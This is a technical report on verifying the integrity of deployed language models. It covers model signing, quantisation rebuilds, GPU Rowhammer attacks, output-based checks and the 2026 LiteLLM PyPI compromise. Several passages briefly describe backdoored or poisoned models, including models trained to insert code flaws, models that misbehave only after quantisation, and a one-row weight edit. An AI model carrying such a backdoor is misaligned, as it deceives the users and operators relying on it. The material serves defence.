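Recorded digests let a team recognise files it has seen before. To check files it has never seen, it needs a signature from the developer. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common format for such signatures. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for the security of open-source software. The format works with any type of model file, and the signing tool proceeds in four steps:

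1. It computes the digest of every file in the model folder.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest in a fixed layout, so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them, such as a certificate, in a separate file called a bundle.

The bundle, usually named `model.sig`, can sit next to the model because the tool does not alter the model's files. Inside the bundle, an envelope joins the manifest, a statement in the in-toto format, to the signature. The outer layer adds the verification material.

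The developer could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that someone could then mix signed files from different versions. An old tokenizer and new weights would each pass verification, even though the developer never released them together. Putting the whole model into one archive and signing that would prevent mixing, but even a small change would mean signing and distributing the whole archive again. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and IBM, gives two more reasons for a manifest in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A computer can hash many files in parallel, and a user who needs only the safetensors version of a model can check those files without downloading the pickle version.

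The server's operator verifies a model by checking that the signature matches the manifest, that the signer is someone the operator has chosen to trust for this model, and that every file on disk has the digest listed for it in the manifest.

Suppose an attacker with access to the team's model storage changes one file, `tokenizer.json`. Swapping the numbers the tokenizer assigns to "yes" and "no" would reverse some of the model's answers without changing the weights. A real tokenizer file is several megabytes, but in this example it contains only the word "hello", which the attacker changes to "Hello".

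The manifest lists `tokenizer.json` with a digest beginning 2cf24dba. The attacker has not touched the bundle, so the verifier finds that the signature matches the manifest and the signer is correct. The thirty weight files match too. But the tokenizer's digest is now 185f8db3…, so the verifier reports a failure and the server does not start.

The attacker might try to fix the mismatch by writing 185f8db3… into the manifest. The tokenizer then matches the manifest, but the manifest no longer matches the developer's signature. If the attacker signs the new manifest with a different key, the signature matches but the identity check fails. Red Hat demonstrated the basic effect by signing one of IBM's Granite models, verifying it successfully, and then deleting its configuration file. The next verification failed with "Signature mismatch".

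### Keyless signing, company certificates and bare keys

The identity check depends on how the signer's public key is tied to a person or organisation. OMS supports several methods, the simplest of which is a bare key, where the developer generates a key pair and gives the public key to everyone who needs to verify the signature. With a certificate, a certificate authority, which can be a department of the same company, signs a statement that the public key belongs to a named team. Both methods require someone to guard a private key for years. PyPI's *Model Signing*, the documentation for the standard signing tool, describes support for hardware devices that use a key without releasing it.

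Developers who use Sigstore, an open-source signing project, do not have to guard a signing key, because its "keyless" signing uses each key only once. The signing program creates a temporary key pair, and the developer logs in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or the company's own login service. The provider issues an identity token, a signed statement of who has logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the temporary public key to that identity. The program signs the manifest, records the signing in a public log and discards the private key.

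The certificate expires long before most users verify the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the bundle therefore includes proof of the log entry, so a verifier can confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. If a company also monitors the log for signatures made in its name, a rogue employee cannot sign a model in secret.

| Method | What the server needs in advance | If someone steals the signing key | At an offline site |
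|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless | Sigstore's root certificates and log keys; the expected identity and provider | The key is useless after a few minutes, but a stolen login still works | Awkward, because staff must bring in updated roots by hand |
| Company certificate | The company's root certificate and the expected name | The company revokes the certificate and informs every server | Suitable if the company already runs a certificate authority |
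| Bare key | The public key | The team replaces the public key on every server | Suitable for one or two signers and a few servers |

A verifier with stored copies of the root certificates can check a keyless signature offline, because the bundle contains the log's proof. Kliukovkin's recommendation to use keys or certificates for clusters without an internet connection is therefore somewhat too strict, as it assumes that keyless verification has to contact Sigstore's public services. But the stored copies go out of date, and an offline site may not learn when the certificates change. A practical arrangement is to verify the developer's keyless signature on a connected machine and then sign the same manifest with a company key. The offline servers then need only the company's public key or root certificate.

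Public keyless signing records the signer's identity and the time of each signature in a public log, which could show competitors how often a company releases an internal model. A company that wants to avoid this can run a private Sigstore service or use certificates instead.

### Mistakes that make verification useless

With keyless signing, anyone who has an email account can produce a valid signature, so a script that checks only whether a signature is valid will accept an attacker's. IBM avoids this in its instructions for Granite. The verification command specifies both the expected signer, an ibm.com address, and the expected identity provider, IBM's own login service. Checking the provider matters because a careless or malicious one could issue a token with the same address.

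Checking the signer doesn't confirm that a file is the intended model. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older release with a known flaw, or a different model by the same developer, and either would carry a genuine signature. He proposes that the policy also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. Adding the digest of the whole manifest to the team's configuration is stricter and takes one line.

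A verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest will miss a Python file that someone has added to the folder. It should also list the files on disk and reject any that are not in the manifest. IBM's instructions require that nobody has added, removed or changed any files, and they exempt only Git's own records. Exemptions should be few, because each one gives an attacker a place to put something. Developers can also leave files unchecked by signing too little. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that works when a developer signs the weights but leaves out templates and configuration files, and reports that signing and checking the whole release prevents it.

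Many operators also take the expected value from the same place as the file. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service, where an intruder could replace all three. A team can greatly reduce this risk by downloading the certificate once, confirming its digest through another channel and storing the certificate with the team's configuration. NVIDIA does recommend checking the digest of the verification tool, which users install from a public package index.

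An attacker who can alter the model can usually delete the signature next to it, so a server that only warns about a missing signature gives no protection. Kliukovkin's design stops the server from starting after any verification error, including a missing bundle or a crash in the verifier. This lets an attacker keep the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The design also has a warning-only mode, which he intends for a limited period while a company adds signatures to its existing models.

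### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and says it is the first major hub to do so. One signed entry, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131.43 GB, close to the size of the model in the example. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released these files, but a user still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained them correctly from Meta.

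IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity and Sigstore. Developers did not have to change how they worked, which removes a major obstacle to adoption. But such a signature shows only which account uploaded the model. A thief with the account's password would also get a valid signature. An intruder who controlled the hub's login system could obtain signatures in any user's name, although Sigstore's log would record them.

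Elsewhere, signing is still uncommon. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found that developers on open hubs rarely sign complete releases, because they treat templates and configuration files as things users are free to edit. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that operators still had to set up verification by hand on the download path. Red Hat sells a tool that adds a verification step to Kubernetes deployments, but it checks files already on disk and is not connected to the platform's download process.

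The team in the example probably won't find a developer's signature for the model it wants. It can still create a manifest after the first download, sign it with a company key and require that signature on every server. This protects the model against tampering after signing, including by an intruder in the team's own storage.

### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Verification has to read every byte of the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a typical 100 GB model at several minutes on an ordinary processor. Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to a download. On his test machine, a 140 GB model took 37 minutes to download. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the disk could write. Hashing the files after the download added 20 minutes,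 or 53%.

Those 20 minutes were mostly due to a slow disk. The second pass ran at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of 131. A modern solid-state drive reads several gigabytes per second, and the manifest lists a digest for each file, so several processor cores can share the work. If one core hashes half a gigabyte per second, eight cores could check the example model in about 35 seconds, which is acceptable at startup. CoSAI recommends checking a model both after the download and immediately before loading, because someone could change the files in between.

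*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes model weights on the GPU. SHA-256 normally processes a file in sequence, with each step depending on the one before, so a GPU's thousands of cores cannot share a single file. Sentry therefore uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block independently, and then hashes the digests in pairs, halving their number each round until one remains. The 140 GB model would require about 17 million blocks and 25 rounds of pairing.

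PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so Sentry's simplest version copies them into one continuous region before hashing them, which temporarily doubles the memory needed. A second version uses a table of addresses to hash the layers where they are. For GPT2-XL, which occupied 8.6 GB, this took 54 MB of extra memory. It was also the fastest version in most tests, running 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU.

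The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. Gan and Ghodsi report that the CPU took up to 26 seconds for that model, depending on the function. If SHA3 was the slowest, Sentry took about a tenth of a second with it, processing nearly 90 GB per second. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, at most 30-fold on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

Sentry checks the weights after they have reached the GPU, which leaves an attacker less opportunity to change them between verification and use. But the largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, GPT2-XL, has only 1.6 billion weights, about 2% as many as the example model. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and its digest differs from the file digests in a normal manifest, so the developer would have to sign it separately. The tokenizer and chat template never enter GPU memory, so they still need the ordinary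 check. For a team that restarts its server once a week, 35 seconds of ordinary hashing is the simpler choice. Sentry would make more sense for a service that loads models many times an hour.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

A signature is reliable only while nobody can forge one. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards institute, designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued with seven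 other companies including Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

Many model signatures use ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves, but the announcement names no algorithms, so a team cannot tell from it whether its signatures are at risk. Even if someone could forge the developer's signature, a SHA-256 digest recorded in the team's own configuration would still expose a changed file, provided SHA-256 is sound. It probably is if the findings leave SLH-DSA intact, because that NIST post-quantum standard builds signatures entirely from hash functions such as SHA-256.

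A newer signing algorithm may also need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The finding affected no production system, but a team that had built its verification around HAWK would have had to replace it. It is safer to make the algorithm a setting the team can change.

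The bundle format helps with this because the signature is separate from the model, so a developer can re-sign the existing manifest with a new algorithm without changing or redistributing the weights. Post-quantum signatures are larger, typically a few kilobytes where ECDSA needs less than a hundred bytes, but that is trivial beside 140 GB. Updating the verifiers is harder. Every server has to support the new algorithm and then stop accepting the old one, or an attacker could forge an old-style signature. Keyless signing also depends on Sigstore's certificate authority and log, whose own signatures have to change. With a company key, the team can set its own schedule once its tools support the new algorithm.

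The team should do this before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, it could tell a genuine old signature from a forged one only by comparing the model with digests it had recorded earlier.

### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature does not show that the developer trained the model honestly. A developer who trains a model to insert security flaws into code can still sign it. An honest developer may also sign a model without knowing that somebody poisoned its training data.

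Tampering can also happen inside the developer's company. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. If ByteDance had signed those models only on release, the signature would have covered the sabotaged versions. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign as soon as training ends and again on publication. Google (2025) similarly recommends signing during training and verifying before every use. Signing twice would reveal a change made between the two signatures, but not sabotage during training.

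Developers can also sign claims about the files, such as which data they used or how the model scored on a test. CoSAI suggests treating these as statements by an identified party, whom users can stop trusting if a claim turns out to be false. The signature prevents others from altering a claim undetected and makes it hard for the developer to deny having made it, but someone still has to check whether the claim is true.

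Signing also doesn't make the files safe to open. A signed pickle file can run code just as an unsigned one can, so the loader policy applies to signed models too. The signature covers only the exact files in the manifest, so it doesn't cover the quantised copies that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines.

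## Checking that the running model matches the signed one

A developer's signature covers the published files, but a server may run different weights. The most common cause is quantisation, where somebody converts the weights to a smaller format after signing, usually without malicious intent. An attacker may also replace a file after the server has checked it, or corrupt the weights once they are in GPU memory.

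### What determines a quantised file

Suppose the team in the example decides to serve a 35 GB copy of its model that a volunteer made with llama.cpp and published as a GGUF file. The quantiser, the program that makes such copies, divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and replaces each weight with a four-bit code. In simplified form, the server multiplies the code by the scale to get the weight back. With a scale of 0.02, the code 7 gives 0.14 and the code 8 gives 0.16, so an original weight of 0.147 becomes 0.14. The quantiser looks for the scale with the smallest error across the block.

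*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, by Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, identifies five inputs that determine the bytes of the finished file:

- the full-precision weights
- the recipe, meaning the number format for each tensor (a label such as "Q4_K_M" stands for a mixture of formats, and publishers vary the mixture)
- the calibration data, which are statistics from running the model on sample text and which make the scale search favour the most important weights
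- the build environment, meaning the quantiser's version, the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings
- the tokenizer, the chat template and other metadata

The developer's signed digests do not show which bytes a correct copy should contain, because those bytes also depend on the recipe, the calibration data and the build environment.

The build environment matters because computers round differently. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one fused step and round only at the end, while others round the product before adding c. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.01 if the computer first rounds the product to 5.61, but 0.0088 in a fused step. The real differences are far smaller, but they can change which scale the quantiser picks when two are almost equally good.

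Liu and Tsai quantised the same weights on two machines, one with an ARM processor and one with an x86 processor, the type in most servers. With default settings, the results differed for three of the four formats they tested. Compiling the quantiser with fused steps switched off made the results match for all four, with no measurable loss of quality. An outside contributor had already proposed this change to llama.cpp, but its maintainers had not adopted it by September 2026.

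### Rebuilding popular files

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild a file bit for bit. This was partly inevitable, because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Publishers' model descriptions rarely help. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, and none gave the compiler or the arithmetic setting. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

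A verifier can also guess the missing settings and see whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories from one publisher who discloses more than most, using a four-bit and an eight-bit file from each. Using only the published description, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two things the description omitted, the setting for fused steps and the exact recipe, which they read from the published file's header. With these, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on ARM.

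Two of the three failures on ARM were due to a single tensor, in which the two processor types encode zeros differently. The third file, which failed on both machines, came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the computer compiling it. None of the tested combinations of settings reproduced that computer's results.

Liu and Tsai could not recreate the calibration data exactly. They ran the same model on the same text, but all 186 entries differed slightly from the published ones, typically by about 0.005%. Using the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to rebuild a file therefore has to supply the calibration file.

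### What a match proves

If the rebuilt tensors match, the quantiser did not tamper with the weights when shrinking the full-precision file. The comparison left out the metadata, because the quantiser writes local file paths there, so the team still has to compare the chat template with the original. The comparison also started from the publisher's own full-precision GGUF file, so someone has to check that this file came from the developer's signed weights. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository and got an exact match.

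A match does not protect against malicious original weights. Other researchers have prepared models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. An honest quantiser turns such a model into a harmful file, and a rebuild reproduces that file exactly. A publisher could also choose the calibration data maliciously, and a match would confirm only which data the publisher used. A match also does not show that the file works. According to Liu and Tsai, *Broken on Arrival* (2026) ran 327 GGUF files and found defects even in official ones.

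When a rebuild does not match, the cause may be tampering or rounding differences from an unknown build setting. Tampering tends to change individual weights more than rounding does, so a verifier could try to tell them apart statistically. But a verifier who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate so much legitimate variation that an attacker could alter about two million weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model unnoticed.

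A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai changed only the row of numbers that represents one word, and kept each change small enough to pass for rounding. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They conclude that verification must require exact matches.

### Why the quantiser's own signature is not enough

The volunteer could sign the quantised file, but a dishonest volunteer could also sign a backdoored copy. Neither the volunteer's signature nor the developer's signature on the original shows that the copy was made from the original.

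Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a manifest that lists the digest of every input and the build settings. Independent parties would rebuild the file and publish their results in a public log, which users could check instead of rebuilding the file themselves.

The team could also rebuild the quantised model itself, but it would have to download the 140 GB original and run the quantiser, after which it would no longer need the volunteer's copy. Rebuilding is therefore most useful when a few organisations do it for many users. A team that quantises the model in-house should record the five inputs and sign the result with its company key.

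### The arithmetic of spot checks

Checking a random sample of the file looks like a cheaper alternative. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the blocks, one random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding it is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the attacker altered 0.1% of the blocks, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If the attacker altered 1%, about 300 checks give the same chance.

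The method is poor at detecting small, targeted changes. A 70-billion-weight model in this kind of format has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights. If it has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, one word's row contains 8,192 weights, or 32 blocks. To have a 95% chance of finding a change to that row, the verifier would have to check about 25 million blocks, or 9% of the file. If the attacker altered only one block, the verifier would have to check 95% of the blocks for the same chance of finding it.

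Each check also requires the matching part of the original weights. The developer's manifest has one digest per file, so the verifier has to download and hash a whole file to confirm that any part of it is genuine. Random sampling would soon require all thirty files. Spot checks make more sense for a fault that affects a sizeable share of a server's answers.

### Between verification and loading

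Even after a team has verified the whole model file, the server may load something else. Fisa (2026) describes Caleta, a program that starts llama.cpp's server and records each run. Caleta reads the model file, compares its size and SHA-256 digest with a manifest, and refuses to start the server if either doesn't match. Otherwise it passes the file's location to llama.cpp, which opens the file again and loads it. Fisa acknowledges that someone could replace the file between the two readings.

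The gap may last only seconds, but an attacker who can write to the model folder can wait for a restart and swap the file within those seconds. The simplest remedy is to prevent anything on the server from writing to the folder. The team can use a separate account to download and verify the model, then give the inference server read-only access, which also protects the file during later restarts. A loader could instead hash the same bytes it copies into memory, which closes the gap without relying on file permissions.

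If a digest does not match, the team will want to know whether a disk error or an attacker caused the change, but a digest of the whole file shows only that something changed. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) compute a separate digest for each tensor in a safetensors file, including its name, number type and shape, and combine these digests into one. An investigator can then find which tensor changed by comparing the separate digests with those of a good copy. The tests used small synthetic models, so the time needed for 140 GB is unknown, but the team could easily store a list of tensor digests beside its manifest.

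Caleta can also write an execution record containing the digests of the model and the server program, the settings and the network address, but no prompts or answers. This would help a team find out months later which of its machines ran a bad model. The record is weak evidence for anyone else, because Caleta does not sign it and it describes the same program that writes it, so an intruder who controls that program can write anything. Fisa says the record does not prove to a third party what ran, and that such proof would take hardware attestation.

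### Corrupted GPU memory

The weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks after loading. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the cells in neighbouring rows. This can flip bits in memory that the program has no permission to write to. The files on disk do not change, so checking their digests again does not detect the flipped bits.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They could flip only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model. A 16-bit floating-point weight has five exponent bits, and changing the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

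They attacked five image-recognition models, moving each one around in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time. The worst flip for each model cut accuracy from 71% to under 0.1% on average. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%. They needed an average of eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. They did not test language models, but bfloat16, the 16-bit format most language models use, has its highest exponent bit in the same position, and flipping that bit multiplies the weight by far more.

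The attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the model, for instance through a cloud service where customers take turns using it. The attack also required error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit in a group. On the A6000, ECC uses 6.5% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Three more attacks followed in April 2026. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can reach, so the attacker could go on to take over the whole machine. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that one of them, GeForge, also flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that another, GPUBreach, gets from the GPU to the host through memory bugs in NVIDIA's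 driver. It therefore works even when the host has enabled its IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access.

ECC could still stop all of these attacks because they flipped so few bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped enough bits to get past ECC by reading the rows next to the target far more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in defence.

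| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Destroys a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Takes over the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Takes over the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Takes over the host with ECC on |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group of 16 bytes. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and with three it can change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one unrepairable error an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until it was reset. The researchers also took control of the host in an attack that lasted under two minutes, after four days of preparation.

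The two 80 GB cards in each of the example team's machines are probably safe from these attacks. Data-centre cards of that size use HBM memory, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped a bit on the HBM cards tested. Tom's Hardware reports that most of 25 cards with GDDR6 memory proved vulnerable to the April attacks, but newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 did not. A team with workstation cards should switch on ECC, because ECC still stops the weaker attacks, and should avoid sharing a GPU with anyone it does not trust. Restarting the server reloads the weights from disk and removes any corruption in them.

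### Comparing answers with a reference model

The team can also check the server's output, which tests the files, the software and the memory together. But it can't simply send the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, because even servers running the correct model can give different ones. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests it is handling, and the order affects rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and produced 80 different texts. A single different token can make the rest of an answer diverge completely (*IMMACULATE*, 2026).

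DiFR avoids this by checking the answer one token at a time:

1. The server generates an answer using a random seed that the verifier knows. For each token, it adds random noise from the seed to the model's score for every candidate and picks the highest total.
2. The verifier gives the prompt and the complete answer to a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, so an early difference cannot throw off the later ones.
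3. The verifier adds the same noise and finds the token it would have picked.
4. If the server picked another token, the verifier measures how far that token's total falls below the highest.
5. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Suppose the server's totals for "red" and "blue" are 5.10 and 5.12, so it picks "blue". The verifier rounds slightly differently and gets 5.13 and 5.12, so it would have picked "red". The gap between the verifier's two totals is only 0.01, which is normal. A server running a different model would produce large gaps much more often.

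In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. DiFR could distinguish a four-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the conversation's working memory at eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the models, differences between two types of GPU were large enough to hide the smallest changes, so the verifier should use the same hardware as the server if possible.

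vLLM already lets callers set the seed, so the team could replay a sample of its own traffic on a separate machine. That machine has to get its model and template from the signed originals. If it copies them from the server, both will give the same wrong answers. Sampling can also miss an altered chat template that acts only on a certain phrase. If one request in 1,000 contains the phrase, the team has to replay about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one.

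### Testing an outside provider

If the gateway sends some requests to an outside provider, the team may be able to check only the text of the answers. A provider could save money by using a smaller model than the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights.

A complete switch is fairly easy to detect. With 250 requests per test, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguished the claimed model from a substitute in all 240 pairings of 16 models. Detection is harder if the provider switches models for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined a small model whose provider answers 10% of requests with a four-bit copy. On a well-chosen prompt, the test detected the copy 42% of the time, so each request had a 4.2% chance of exposing it.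 By the spot-check formula, about 70 requests give a 95% chance of detection. On a prompt with more predictable answers, the test detected the copy only 6% of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate of 5%.

Honest providers also use different settings for randomness and repetition, often without documenting them. To allow for this, *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the claimed model locally and computes how unlikely each answer is under that model. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers and counts the remaining outliers. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of tests. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests never detected it under comparable conditions.

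The test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a GPU, so a team could run it every week. However, it requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed commercial models. API-TAIL also failed to detect a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings.

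## Pinning and verifying software packages

Even a verified model runs alongside hundreds of Python packages, and a malicious package could change the model's weights in memory or disable the program that checks its digests.

### From one request to hundreds of packages

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. To install vLLM, the standard installer, pip, first reads a list of the packages vLLM requires and the allowed versions of each, such as "2.0 or later". It normally picks the newest allowed version of each package, then reads that package's own list, and continues until it has covered every requirement. If two requirements conflict, pip tries an older version.

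The result of installing an unpinned package depends on what other people have uploaded by then, so the same command can install different code on Tuesday than on Monday, even if nobody on the team has changed anything.

A package can run its own code at several points:

- During installation, if it comes as source code. The installer then runs the package's build script. Most packages also come ready-built as a wheel, an archive that the installer only unpacks.
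- Whenever Python starts. Python looks in its package folder for files ending in `.pth` and runs any line in them that begins with "import". It also runs a file called `sitecustomize.py` if it finds one.
- When a program imports the package.
- When a program calls one of the package's functions.

A team can configure pip to accept only wheels, which prevents build scripts from running. But a wheel can still contain a startup file, which runs even if no program uses the package.

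### What a lockfile adds to a version number

A lockfile records the outcome of pip's choices so that every later installation repeats them. It works as follows:

1. The team lists the packages it wants, for example `litellm>=1.80` for the LiteLLM gateway.
2. A locking tool such as uv or pip-compile works out the full set once. It writes down the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones, and the SHA-256 digest of each file. For LiteLLM 1.82.6, the digest begins 164a3ef3.
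3. Someone reviews the lockfile and stores it with the team's configuration.
4. On each server, the installer takes the versions from the lockfile. It computes the digest of every file it downloads and stops if one differs, or if a package requires something that the lockfile does not list.

At 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026, the newest version of LiteLLM, 1.82.8, was malicious. A server installing `litellm>=1.80` at that time would have installed the malware. A server installing `litellm==1.82.6` would have got a clean LiteLLM, but with the newest permitted versions of many of its dependencies, any of which could have been malicious too. A server using a lockfile would have installed exactly the packages and versions the team had chosen earlier.

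The digests matter when the same version number can lead to different files. PyPI does not let a publisher replace an uploaded file, but a publisher can add another file to a recent release, such as one built for a particular processor, and pip may install that file instead. A company's own download server could also serve an altered copy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that the popular command `pip freeze` does not produce a real lockfile, because it records versions without digests.

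The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes, however, that the malicious LiteLLM was a real PyPI upload with valid digests, so a team that refreshed its lockfile that morning would have locked in the malware. Lockfiles also protect only the builds that use them. FutureSearch, an AI research company, explains that a developer who publishes a library that accepts any recent LiteLLM version passes the risk to everyone who installs it, whatever the developer's own lockfile contains.

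### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Trend Micro (2026) reports that an intruder stole an access token, a string that works like a password, from Trivy's automated build system in late February. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

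On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of an add-on that runs the Trivy scanner on GitHub. A tag is a label that its owner can move to another commit, so projects that had pinned the add-on to one of those tags received malicious code without changing anything. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also released a poisoned version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

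LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline installed the newest Trivy on every run, without pinning a version or checking a digest. LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds two more causes: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. As LiteLLM understands the attack, the poisoned Trivy was able to read those credentials, which a scanner does not need.

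The attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two versions directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway's server file and ran only when a program imported that file, while 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file that ran the code whenever Python started. Installing 1.82.8 was therefore enough, because even the next pip command would start Python and run the code.

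The malware searched the machine for credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) lists the targets as SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware read every secret it could reach and tried to install a backdoor on each machine by starting a privileged container there. The backdoor posed as a system telemetry service and contacted an outside server for instructions, according to the official advisory reproduced in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026).

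### Discovery through a crash

At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of LiteLLM 1.82.8, a FutureSearch engineer had the code editor Cursor open. One of Cursor's plugins required LiteLLM, and the installer fetched 77 packages, including the malicious one. Because of a bug in the malware, its startup file launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. The engineer forced it to restart at 11:09.

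FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code at first called the strange processes harmless and blamed a runaway loop in its own tools. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude Code found the startup file in the LiteLLM package. At 11:58 a fresh download into an isolated container showed that the malware was still on PyPI, and the engineer emailed PyPI's security team. The company's own project was safe because it had pinned an older LiteLLM, but the malware had come in through an editor plugin that the pin did not cover.

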